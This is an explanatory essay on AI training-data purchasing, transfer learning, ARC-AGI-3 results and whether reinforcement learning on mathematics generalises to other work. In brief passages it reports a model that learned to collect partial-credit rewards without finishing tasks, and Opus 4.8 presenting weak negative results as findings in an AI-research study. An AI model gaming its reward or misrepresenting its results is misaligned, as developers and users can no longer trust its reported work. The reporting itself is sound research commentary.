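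Mercor's revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from AI model developers, according to a report by The Information that 茄子 (2026) relays in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”*. About two thirds of Mercor's revenue goes to its experts. If they earned $100 an hour on average, that would pay for roughly four million hours of work in six months, about as much as 2,000 people work in a year.

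Developers also buy practice environments from other companies. SemiAnalysis' *RL environments and RL for science* reports that a copy of a website typically costs $20,000 and that OpenAI has bought hundreds. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned a price of about $300,000 for a faithful copy of a complicated product such as Slack. Individual tasks usually cost $200 to $2,000, and a developer that wants exclusive use pays four or five times as much.

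The computing used to train on a task can cost more than the task itself. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* estimates that one attempt uses $7.50 of computing, or $2,400 for five training runs of 64 attempts each. Mechanize sells training environments, so it has an interest in persuading developers to pay for expensive ones. But its basic point is sensible, since a developer that spends $2,400 on computing for a badly designed $200 task has wasted most of its money.

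Overall, data are still cheap compared with computing. Barber and Denain cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year. At its rate of spending in the third quarter of 2026, the company spends $1 billion on computing and infrastructure every nine or ten days.

At the usual prices, a billion dollars would buy between 500,000 and five million tasks, or 500 to 5,000 for each of a thousand occupations if they were spread evenly. *Tulu 3* used about 30,000 problems for mathematics and instruction following alone. Whether 500 tasks would be enough for a model to learn an occupation depends mostly on how much carries over from its earlier training.

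Money may not be the main constraint. Barber and Denain's interviewees said that managing experts and checking their output was harder than finding them, partly because some contractors may secretly use a language model to do the work. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* explains that environments also lose value as models improve, which encourages sellers to find as many customers as possible quickly. American data companies sell about $500 million of data a year to Chinese developers, although EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) notes that this covers all kinds of data labelling, with no separate figure for environments.

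Developers are mostly buying practice for their models at computer work, such as fixing code, filing expenses and editing spreadsheets. Expert rubrics extend this to fields such as medicine and law, but the model's answer is then judged by an expert's opinion rather than by the outcome. Chiao can tell a model whether its advice about a child's fever is safe and clear, but a developer who wants to know whether a treatment kept patients alive for five years has to wait five years or find existing records.

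## How much new data can earlier learning replace?

Earlier learning can replace most of the data a new task would otherwise need, if the task overlaps with what the model already knows. In a 2021 experiment, a small model first trained on ordinary text learned as much from a little Python code as an untrained model would have learned from several hundred times that amount. The benefit shrinks as the amount of new data grows and as the new task becomes less like the old ones. It can also be hard to tell whether a model learned a task quickly or had already trained on something very similar.

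### Why earlier training helps

A network learns parts it can reuse on other tasks. A network trained to recognise animals in photographs contains detectors for edges, textures and simple shapes, which are also useful for reading X-rays. A language model may use some of the same mechanisms to work out which noun "it" refers to and to match a variable in a program to its definition.

Pretraining also gives the model a better starting point. Suppose a million rules could explain a new task, and each yes-or-no example eliminates half of the remaining rules. Finding the right rule takes about 20 examples. If earlier learning has narrowed the million down to eight, it takes three. But if the right rule isn't among the eight, no number of examples will help until the model widens its search beyond them.

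Some tasks are also less new to a model than they look. The web has many reviews followed by star ratings and many English sentences beside their French translations, so a model asked to rate a review or translate a sentence has in effect seen the task many times. Such examples are least likely to help in a low-data domain, because a skill that nobody has recorded won't be in the training text.

### When it fails

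The computer scientist Shai Ben-David and colleagues proved a limit in 2010, in *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains*, on how badly a rule learned in one domain can do in another. For questions with yes-or-no answers,

new error ≤ old error + d + λ

- d is the distance between the domains. Take two rules that the learner could have picked, and compare how often they disagree in the old domain with how often they disagree in the new one. d is the largest such difference for any pair of rules.
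- λ is the error of the best shared rule, meaning the one whose errors in the two domains add up to the smallest total.

The formula comes from adding up three facts. In the new domain, the learned rule can be wrong only where the best shared rule is wrong or where the two rules disagree. The two rules disagree at most d more often in the new domain than in the old one. In the old domain, they disagree only where one of them is wrong.

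For example, an AI could learn to spot pneumonia from the lungs in an X-ray, or from a mark that one hospital prints on scans from its emergency ward. At that hospital, the two rules disagree on 2% of scans. At a hospital without the mark, they disagree on 40%, so d is at least 38 percentage points. An AI that misreads 3% of scans at the first hospital could therefore misread 41% or more at the second. The formula gives only an upper limit on errors, so the AI might also do well if it happened to learn the rule about lungs.

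A different problem arises when λ is large, which means that no single rule works well in both domains. For example, "Gift" means "poison" in German, so what a model learned about the word from English hinders it in German.

### A scaling law for transfer

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, measured how much new data pretraining replaces. They trained networks of many sizes to predict Python code. Some networks started from nothing, and others had first trained on 24 billion characters of ordinary text. For each pretrained network, they asked how much extra Python an untrained network of the same size would have needed to predict code equally well. They called this amount the "effective data transferred", D_T, and found that

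D_T = k × D_F^α × N^β

- D_F is the number of characters of Python used for fine-tuning.
- N is the number of parameters in the network.
- For transfer from text to Python, k is 19,000, α is 0.18 and β is 0.38.

Take a network with 40 million parameters and 300,000 characters of Python, which is about as much text as a short novel. 300,000 to the power 0.18 is about 9.7, and 40 million to the power 0.38 is about 774. Multiplying these by 19,000 gives 142 million characters, or 475 times the Python the network actually saw. (The paper's graph of this case shows a multiplier of about 1,000. The formula summarises many training runs, so it can miss a single one by a factor of two.)

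| New Python (characters) | Effective data transferred | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | 142 million | 475 |
| 3 million | 215 million | 72 |
| 30 million | 326 million | 11 |

The amount transferred keeps rising down the table, but the multiplier falls quickly, because ten times as much Python raises D_T by a factor of only about 1.5. This is probably because text and code share their most basic patterns, such as paired brackets, recurring names, and words that tend to follow others. An untrained network has to learn these from its first few million characters of Python, while a pretrained one has already learned them. With more Python, the untrained network learns the basics too, and both networks have to learn the details found only in Python.

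Larger networks learned more from the same data. Making a network ten times as large raises D_T, the amount of Python data that pretraining replaces, about 2.4 times. Getting the same increase by adding data would take roughly a hundred times as much Python. When the amount of Python was small and fixed, networks trained from scratch stopped improving as they grew, but pretrained networks kept improving. This matters for domains with little data because a developer can usually pay for a larger model even when there is no more data to buy.

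Pretraining on data more similar to Python also helped. When half of the pretraining data was code in other programming languages, such as Java and C, the constants changed to 210,000 for k and 0.096 for α, which raises the multiplier in the example from 475 to about 1,800. Hernandez and colleagues were a bit surprised that the other languages didn't help more.

The researchers also checked whether the ordinary text had already contained some Python. Before any fine-tuning, the larger networks predicted Python about as well as if they had trained on an amount of Python equal to 0.3% of the text. If the text had contained that much, adding the same amount again should have doubled the effective data. Instead, the effective data rose by a factor of 4.5, so most of the original effect was probably real transfer.

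Pretraining could also hurt performance. Networks with only a million parameters did better when trained from scratch once they had more than about 100 million characters of Python, and extra fine-tuning didn't help the pretrained ones catch up. Hernandez and colleagues called this "ossification" and compared it to an athlete who has picked up bad habits. They acknowledged that better tuning might fix it.

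### What later work changed

The 2021 formula describes one pair of domains, and it measures how well a network predicts the next piece of code, not whether its programs run. It also has no term for the amount of pretraining. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) added one, using a model with 2.8 billion parameters:

error = (A × p^(−α) + G) × f^(−β) + E

Here p is the amount of pretraining data, f is the amount of fine-tuning data, and E is the irreducible error. α and β are new constants, unrelated to those above. The important addition is G, the "transfer gap", which remains however large p gets. Only more fine-tuning data can reduce its effect.

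The benefit of more pretraining depends heavily on G. Suppose, for illustration, that β is 0.3. If G makes up half of the sum in brackets, unlimited pretraining would halve the removable error, as would ten times as much fine-tuning data. If G makes up nine tenths, unlimited pretraining would help only as much as about 40% more fine-tuning data. The study found that the gap varied a lot between datasets, so the amount of fine-tuning data that pretraining replaces in one field is a poor guide to the amount it replaces in another.

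*Scaling Laws for Data-Efficient Visual Transfer Learning* (2025) found that performance on new image tasks depended most on pretraining data, followed by model size, and that fine-tuning data had a fairly modest effect. This is encouraging for fields with few examples, as long as their images resemble the pretraining images.

The original experiment would also be hard to repeat with a leading model today. Developers now include so much code in pretraining that Python is no longer a new domain. Researchers studying transfer have to find a domain the model hasn't already seen.

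### Kalamang

Kalamang is a good candidate because it has fewer than 200 speakers, in the Indonesian part of New Guinea, and almost no presence on the web, but the linguist Eline Visser has written a detailed grammar of it. In 2023, Garrett Tanzer, Visser and colleagues used it to test in-context learning in *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book*. They gave language models passages from the grammar, a word list and some translated sentences, then asked them to translate new sentences.

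Each translation received a score from 0 to 100 based on how many short strings of letters it shared with a correct version. The best model scored 44.7 into English and 45.8 into Kalamang, while a person who had studied the same materials scored 51.6 and 57.0. In early 2024, Google put the whole book into the prompt of Gemini 1.5, which could take in far more text than earlier models. Gemini translated into Kalamang about as well as the human learner but was still clearly behind when translating into English.

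Many people took this to mean that a model could acquire the skill by reading a textbook. Seth Aycock and colleagues tested that interpretation later in 2024, in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* A grammar book contains explanations, such as how the language marks possession, and example sentences with translations. They gave models each part separately and found that almost all of the improvement came from the example sentences. A small conventional translation program, fine-tuned on the examples, did about as well as a large language model given the book.

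Gemini's result is still impressive as learning from few examples, since translation systems usually train on millions of sentence pairs. It is much weaker evidence that models can learn a skill from an explanation. This matters because many low-data domains have plenty of manuals but very few worked cases. The human learner also had both parts of the book, so the comparison doesn't show how well a person would have done with the explanations alone.

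### Do people need less data than models?

People seem to need far less data than models, but how much less depends on what they are learning. Meta trained Llama 3, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, or pieces of words. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by age 13, less than a hundred-thousandth as much.

That ratio exaggerates the difference, because Llama 3 also learned more law, medicine and programming than any 13-year-old knows. The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition, makes a better comparison by limiting models to training on at most 100 million words. In 2024, the winning model picked the grammatical sentence out of a pair about 86% of the time, compared with roughly 89% for an individual person. On a test of everyday knowledge, such as where an object is after someone turns around, it scored under 60%, while guessing would get 50%.

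A child-sized amount of text therefore seems to be enough to learn most of English grammar, but not how the world works. Children learn much about the world by looking, touching and asking. But adding pictures isn't an easy fix, since no entry trained on both text and images beat the organisers' baselines that year.

The early BabyLM models also had an advantage over children, because they could be trained on the same text hundreds of times. Entries that used more computing power tended to do better in 2024, and the organisers limited models to ten passes through the data in 2025. More computing can make up for less data up to a point, which is useful when processors are easier to get than examples.

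Games show a larger gap. According to *unsolved research problems on the road to agi*, AlphaStar played the equivalent of 60,000 years of StarCraft II against itself to reach the level of a top human player. That is at least a thousand times what a professional could play in a lifetime. But AlphaStar knew nothing except StarCraft, whereas a person trying the game for the first time already understands maps, armies and running out of money. As Hernandez and colleagues point out, people need so little practice partly because they transfer what they have already learned.

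Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, suspects that people learn more quickly than AI models partly because they have a better way of learning, and not only because of prior knowledge. In November 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that "these models somehow just generalize dramatically worse than people". He said evolution may have prepared people to see and move, but mathematics and programming are too recent for it to have prepared people for them, and people learn these quickly too.

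This is a reasonable inference, though people's evolved abilities probably help indirectly with mathematics, as they do with building submarines. He was also describing the models of late 2025.

### Learning unfamiliar games

A fairer comparison gives an adult and a pretrained model a task that is new to both. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, introduces 135 small video games for this purpose. The player sees a grid of coloured squares and can press a few keys or click on a square. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. The games contain no words, numbers or recognisable pictures, so facts from the web should be of little use.

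The score depends on how many moves a player makes compared with a fairly good human beginner. If the beginner needs 10 moves to finish a level and the AI needs 100, the AI gets (10/100)², or 1%. An AI that finished every level in twice as many moves as the beginner would score 25%. So a score of 0.5% doesn't mean that a model won one game in 200. The foundation's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it, not that everyone did.

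The best score at the launch in March 2026 was 0.5%, by Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.6 Sol later reached 7.8%, and ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9% with a second harness. A harness is the software that connects a model to the game, and the Standard one is the fairest basis for comparing companies.

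The two harnesses differ in what the model remembers. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model chooses to write. The other harness also uses two features that OpenAI built, which preserve the model's private reasoning between moves and condense long histories. These features had raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 7.8% to 38.3% in OpenAI's own tests, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

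The extra memory isn't cheating, because a person who forgot their reasoning after every move would also play badly. Chollet himself considers such settings fair if they weren't made for the test and every customer can use them. But the jump from 62.7% to 99.9% comes from better memory, not faster learning, so the lower figure is the better measure of progress since March.

Even so, the way models play has changed. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes earlier models that identified what a key did but couldn't turn it into a general rule, or mistook the game for another one from their training. Astra wrote down each game's rules in its own logical shorthand and used them to plan. It needed fewer moves than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

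### Quick learner or well prepared?

The score counts only the moves made during the test. Chollet's own definition of intelligence also takes account of what a learner has practised before, which the test does not measure. A student who has taken a thousand mock exams will answer new questions faster than an equally bright student who has taken none.

The foundation had this problem with its earlier puzzles too. In the 2025 competition on ARC-AGI-2, the top entry scored 24%, as Chollet, Knoop and colleagues report in *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). By July 2026, Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4%, though on a different set of hidden puzzles and without the contest's limits. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that developers can have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers by computer and train on the results, perhaps millions of times. It also reports that Google's Gemini 3, while working on one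 puzzle, used the correct ARC code for colours (3 for green, 6 for magenta), although the prompt had mentioned neither the code nor the test's name.

With ARC-AGI-3, the foundation tried to make such preparation less useful. It published only 25 easy games and withheld the other 110, whose mechanics are mostly different. One experiment suggests that narrow preparation doesn't help much with other games. Researchers built a harness around a few of the public games. With it, Claude Opus 4.6's score on a version of one game rose from 0% to 97.1%, but its score on another game stayed at 0%.

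But training could be more flexible than a harness. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public, and could have trained it on games of the same general kind. There is no proof that it did, but Guanghan Ning, who keeps a private set of puzzle games called Witness, found that Opus 5 improved much less on these games than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than the older Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

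Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, replied that one bad game could be a fluke, since Opus 4.8 also beat Opus 5 on a few ARC-AGI-3 games. Ning agreed that Opus 5 had improved on Witness as a whole. The evidence suggests that Opus 5 became better at learning new games, but that its ARC-AGI-3 score overstates the improvement.

There is less evidence about Astra. If it had become a much better learner in general, it would probably have improved at most other things too. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that in tests by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, Astra did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol at customer support, scientific programming and reasoning over long documents. This evidence is only indirect, because those tests mostly measure the skills a model already has rather than how quickly it learns new ones.

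Moves are also a narrow measure of efficiency, because thinking between them doesn't count against the score. Astra's run with the Standard harness cost about $26,000, or just under $500 a game. Spending that much to save moves is worthwhile if each move stands for a week in a laboratory, but not if moves take little time or money. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, and points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

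Preparation and quick learning can also go together. Practising thousands of different games may teach a model to explore, form a hypothesis and test it, which would be a valuable kind of transfer. Nobody has measured how far that transfer reaches. Researchers would have to test a model on a new type of task before any developer had seen the format. The launch of ARC-AGI-3 came fairly close to such a test, although a preview had appeared the summer before, and no model reached 1%.

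## Does training on mathematics and code improve other kinds of work?

Training on mathematics and code makes models better at some other kinds of work and worse at a few. In most experiments, a model trained on mathematics also improves at programming and science questions. It gains less in conversation, often gains nothing in law or medicine, and may get worse at following instructions. Part of the benefit probably comes from drawing out abilities the model already had from pretraining.

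### Why developers choose work that a computer can check

Reinforcement learning takes an enormous number of attempts, and each one has to be graded. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a fairly small academic experiment, a model wrote 16 answers to each of 512 problems and repeated this 200 times, producing about 1.6 million answers. An expert who spent five minutes grading each answer would need about 68 working years, while an automatic check costs almost nothing.

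GRPO, a common training method, scores each answer relative to the model's other answers to the same problem. An answer with reward r gets the "advantage"

A = (r − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

and training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. Suppose two of eight answers are correct. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer gets +1.7 and each wrong one −0.6. If all eight are wrong, they all have the same reward and the model learns nothing. So developers need problems that a computer can grade and that the model sometimes solves.

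Optimists predict that practice on mathematics and code teaches general habits, such as planning and checking one's work. *LegalOne* (2026), a paper on a legal model, explains one of its results in a similar way. The model's reinforcement learning used only legal problems, but its general reasoning improved too, and the paper attributes this to the strict logic that legal problems require.

Sceptics predict that models mostly learn skills tied to the tasks they practise. The AI researcher Andrew Ng argues in *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General* that progress is piecemeal, with laboratories preparing data for one niche at a time and building practice environments for narrow tasks such as using a web browser. Thane Ruthenis predicted in his March 2025 essay *A Bear Case* that reinforcement learning "will not meaningfully generalize beyond domains with easy verification".

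### Practising only mathematics

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 open models that were good at mathematics. Some were better than their base models at other kinds of work, and some were worse. Models trained with reinforcement learning usually did better at this other work than models trained with supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to copy worked solutions.

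Those models differed in many other ways, so Huan and colleagues trained one model, Qwen3-14B-Base, by both methods on the same mathematics problems. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate correct solutions from a larger model. In reinforcement learning, it wrote its own solutions and received a reward when the final answer was right.

| Test | Before | Reinforcement learning | Supervised fine-tuning |
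|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 13.0 | 55.7 | 52.0 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| HeadQA (healthcare exams) | 37.6 | 40.2 | 34.8 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |
| CoQA (questions in a conversation) | 10.0 | 28.2 | 1.7 |

Both methods improved mathematics by about the same amount, but only reinforcement learning left the model better at everything else in the table.

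The size of the transfer is less certain. Huan and colleagues divide the average relative gain on other reasoning tests by the average relative gain in mathematics, which gives 80% for reinforcement learning. The figure falls to about 15% without ACPBench, a planning test on which the score rose from 10.7 to 65.4. Cheng and colleagues tested the same base model on ACPBench before any training and it scored 54.3, so the 10.7 probably reflects how Huan and colleagues asked the questions or read the answers.

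Cheng and colleagues repeated the reinforcement learning with the same mathematics data. Qwen again improved at programming (29.4 to 35.3 on LiveCodeBench) and graduate science (42.4 to 47.3), but it got worse at following instructions (66.2 to 59.6) and using software tools (30.9 to 22.7). It improved on eight of the 14 tests outside mathematics. Google's Gemma 3, trained on the same problems, improved on only four. Gemma's tool use improved by nine points, but its science and planning got worse.

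Their explanation is that reinforcement learning mostly changes which strategies a model chooses. Suppose that on some new task a model gives a quick answer 50% of the time, reasons step by step 30% of the time and works backwards from the goal 20% of the time. Training on mathematics rewards the last two and eliminates the quick answer. In the idealised version of their theory, the remaining strategies stay in the same proportion to each other, so step-by-step reasoning rises to 60% and working backwards to 40%. If the new task requires working backwards, the model is now twice as likely to pick the right strategy. If it requires a quick answer, the chance has fallen to zero. The same training can therefore help with one task and hurt another, depending on what the model tended to do before.

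### Is reinforcement learning special?

The contrast between the two training methods has weakened since 2025. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the comparison was unfair, because reinforcement learning typically uses many answers to each problem and supervised fine-tuning often uses one. When Hou and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics, reinforcement learning raised its average on general reasoning tests from 33.8 to 43.8, and supervised fine-tuning with one answer per problem did worse. Supervised fine-tuning did about as well when it used as many answers as reinforcement learning had (about 138,000, most of them wrong). Larger datasets included more of the rare ways to solve a problem, and Hou and colleagues found that these helped with other kinds of reasoning.

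Training on their best dataset even worked better than reinforcement learning. But 90% of that dataset came from a model that had already been trained with reinforcement learning, so the result doesn't show that developers could skip it.

*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) had also argued that, with suitable data, supervised fine-tuning can match reinforcement learning. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that performance in other fields first fell and then recovered as training continued, so a short experiment can make supervised fine-tuning look worse than it is. The models still became less safe.

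Supervised fine-tuning seems to generalise well when the training data contains many varied solutions, which a field with few recorded cases can't supply. Reinforcement learning can generate varied solutions during training, but this only helps if something can grade the attempts.

### Which fields benefit?

Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) report the most discouraging results in *Breaking Barriers*. They compared 18 open models with their versions before reinforcement learning. On average, the models had gained 2.9 percentage points on the kinds of task used in that training and lost 3.2 on other kinds. They then trained a small model (1.5 billion parameters) on 40,000 problems from one field at a time. Training on mathematics improved its results on code but worsened them on a group of tests covering law, finance and medicine.

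Hu and colleagues also trained the model directly on knowledge questions of this kind, and its scores on those tests fell too. Since even direct practice didn't help, the lack of improvement from mathematics training is only weak evidence against transfer. A likely reason is that the tests depend on facts, which a small model lacks and can't discover by trial and error. The result also varied with the model. When they trained a different model, Llama 3.2 3B, on mathematics, it gained 6.5 points in mathematics and 1.4 elsewhere.

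Other studies also found that transfer is lopsided. *When Domains Interact* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science, logic or puzzles. Training on any one of these raised its score on a standard mathematics test by roughly 20 points, but its logic and puzzle scores hardly changed unless it was trained on logic or puzzles. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) calculated guaranteed minimum accuracies instead of measuring accuracy directly. Training on mathematics raised this minimum for code, database queries and general reasoning, but the minimum for database queries stayed below 13% whichever other field the model was trained on.

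### New habits or old abilities?

Oddly, training on puzzles can improve a model's mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics does. A plausible explanation is that the model already learned the mathematics in pretraining and needs only a little practice of any kind to use it reliably.

The best evidence for this comes from Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 prompts, varying whether these were competition mathematics or ordinary requests to a chatbot. They also varied whether the reward came from a program that checked the answer or from a reward model, a second AI model trained to predict which response people would prefer.

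| Training | Mathematics (MATH500) | Code (HumanEval) | Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) | Conversation (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, automatic check | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Chat training improved mathematics and code about as much as mathematics training did, though the model never saw a correct answer. It also improved conversation far more than mathematics training did. Most of the gains in mathematics and code appeared within the first 1,000 prompts, which is very little practice for learning new mathematics.

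The gains came partly from better reasoning, not just tidier answers. The share of MATH500 problems that the model got wrong through faulty reasoning fell from 27% to about 20%. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) found that training on a reasoning task improved other abilities only when the rewards depended on correctness. So the reward model in the chat experiment probably favoured sound reasoning as well as pleasant writing.

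Formatting may matter more in other studies. Hou and colleagues' base model scored 9.2% on MMLU-Pro, where guessing among the ten options would give about 10%. After reinforcement learning on mathematics, it scored 45.7%. Part of that gain must come from learning to state an answer in a form the grader can read.

If training only made existing abilities more reliable, the base model should be able to solve the same problems given enough tries. Cheng and colleagues allowed each model 1,024 tries per problem. On the AIME 2024 competition, training doubled the score with one try, but the base model solved 90% of the problems at least once and the trained model solved 83%. On BoxNet, a reasoning task outside the training data, training raised the share of problems solved at least once from 34% to 51%. So training sometimes, but not usually, extends what a model can do.

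The largest spillovers come from raw pretrained models that had never practised answering questions. Gemma and the small model used by Hu and colleagues had already had such practice, and they gained much less outside the fields they practised. This matters for forecasts because leading commercial models have had far more practice than either, so further training may have little ability left to draw out. No outside researcher can run the same experiment at that scale.

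The strongest evidence for general habits comes from a model that could already use tools. In *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-122B on 363 long office tasks with spreadsheets, calendars, files and web pages. None of the tasks involved software engineering, but the model's score on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of fixing problems in real software, rose from 20.5% to 26.3%, or about 42 more tasks out of 731. The trained model ran a formal test of its code in 73% of attempts, up from 37%, although testing was not part of the reward. It also added about a quarter as many lines as before.

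Optimists expect habits like checking one's work to spread across domains. But Mehta and colleagues did only one training run, and they work for Surge AI, which sells training data. They also first trained the model to copy 3,000 successful attempts by another model, Kimi K2.6, so it may have learned the habit from Kimi rather than through its own practice.

### How far behind, and how fast?

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compared how leading models had improved, from any cause, at different kinds of work. A model has a 50% time horizon of 100 minutes if it completes half of the tasks that take a skilled person 100 minutes. METR assumes that the odds of success fall by a constant factor each time task length doubles. With a typical factor of about 1.8, this model would complete 35% of 200-minute tasks and 23% of 400-minute tasks.

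| Kind of work | Horizon in 2025 | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics contests, science questions | Roughly 50 to 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating websites and desktop programs | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Self-driving (Tesla) | Measured differently | About 20 months |

Computer use was far behind software but improving about as fast. A horizon 64 times shorter is six doublings behind, or two years at four months per doubling, which is about the lag METR found. If the rates stay equal, computer use will reach each level two years after software does. Driving is improving more slowly than software, so the gap between them keeps growing. Over five years, a horizon that doubles every 20 months grows eightfold, while one that doubles every four months grows about 33,000-fold.

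Equal rates aren't evidence of transfer, because developers may have worked hard on all these skills. That could also explain the correlations between benchmarks. METR's sample also leans towards work that is easy to score and therefore easy to train models on. It provides little evidence about management or nursing, two of the most common well-paid occupations in the United States.

METR's later measurements mostly concern software. METR (2026) updated its tasks in January and again found that time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Its running tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, still describes similar exponential trends in other domains, with horizons of different lengths. METR expects horizons across all valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

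### Grading work without an answer key

Developers can replace the answer key with a model. *Cross-Domain Hybrid OPD for Generalizable Search Agents* (2026) describes a typical mixture. Automatic checks grade whatever a program can verify. For search results, where several responses might be good, a reward model gives each one a score. It learns from pairs of responses where someone preferred one to the other, using the rule

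P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If A scores one point more than B, the rule predicts that people will prefer A about 73% of the time.

With a rubric, a grader might check whether a market report gives its sources, uses the right year's figures and answers the client's question. Partial credit also helps with training. Mehta and colleagues' model fully completed only 17% of its office tasks in four attempts, but 83% of the tasks produced some reward once the researchers gave credit for individual criteria and for effort. (Their graders were programs, but a model can apply a rubric too.)

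Both methods reward what the grader checks. In an early version of their training, Mehta and colleagues rewarded the model for completing parts of a task, and it learned to collect those rewards instead of finishing the task. Another weakness of a reward model is that it predicts what people would like, not what would succeed, so it could give a high score to a confident sales plan that would lose money.

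In *GDPval* (OpenAI, 2025), professionals from 44 occupations supplied tasks from their own work, and experts compared the AI's results with a person's without knowing which was which. Claude Opus 4.1 matched or beat the person in just under half of the comparisons, and OpenAI later reported about 71% for GPT-5.2. So models can do well at some work that no program can check. But these results don't show that training on mathematics made them good at it, since developers also pay professionals for similar training material.

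Long-running work was less reliable. In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), models ran a simulated vending machine business. The better ones usually made a profit, but every model had runs that failed, for example after it misread a delivery schedule, and it rarely recovered. Newer models have probably improved, partly because developers can use a simulated bank balance as an automatic check in training.

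### Open-ended research

AI research is the work that matters most for a fast takeoff, and much of it cannot be checked automatically. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. The model had six days per question, $3,000 of model use and extra money for experiments. The researchers who wrote those papers then graded its work as if reviewing it for a leading conference.

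They rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Opus 4.8 had done all the engineering without human help and had proposed research directions close to the authors' own. But it tested its ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as findings. It gave up its most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of its model budget unspent.

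General habits of planning and self-correction should have helped here. Opus 4.8 could correct a program, but it couldn't fix a bad research design. It asked for dozens of AI reviews of its drafts. None recommended acceptance, and many raised the same problems that the human reviewers later did. Opus 4.8 had the criticism it needed, but it mostly responded by adding caveats to the paper.

The study is small, and the reviewers had already answered the questions in their own way and knew that an AI had written the papers. This could have biased them, but bias alone probably doesn't explain scores this low. Kirgis and colleagues gave one of the two questions to GPT-5.6 Sol, which had similar problems. They plan to test some of the stronger models that have come out since, using more papers.

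### Which predictions can be scored?

Ruthenis's main prediction was too strong. Training on mathematics improved conversation in a controlled experiment, and training on office work has improved software engineering. He also wrote that models would "reliably fall flat on their faces" outside the environments they had practised in, but Mehta and colleagues' model did not. The evidence better fits a weaker claim, that the effects of training outside the practised field are smaller, less predictable and sometimes harmful.

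He also mostly expected AI to beat FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2025. Epoch AI declared even the hardest tier saturated in September 2026, so he was roughly right about the ability but perhaps early on the date. He warned that if AI solved mathematics, the rest of his predictions might fail too. AI hasn't solved all of mathematics, but the recent answers to open problems, if they hold up, are evidence against his claim that reports of AI making discoveries by itself would turn out to be misleading. It's too early to judge his prediction that current methods won't lead to AGI by the 2030s.

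Ng's description of the work still holds. Developers buy practice environments and expert data one field at a time, as they did when general models first replaced specialised ones. He also expected this piecemeal work, along with some generalisation, to keep producing rapid progress, and it has. A company that can pay for practice in hundreds of fields needs little transfer between them, as long as each has enough data and someone who can grade the attempts.

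The strong version of the optimists' general-habits prediction, that practice at mathematics is enough to improve everything, has failed in the models that researchers have tested. Gemma, for example, got worse on ten of 14 other tests after training on mathematics. METR made a more careful forecast in July 2025. It suggested that even where AI could replace people for only seconds or minutes, horizons might reach days or weeks within five years. Researchers will be able to check this for computer use by 2030, but not for nursing or management until someone measures horizons there.

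## Have language and vision models made robots learn from less data?

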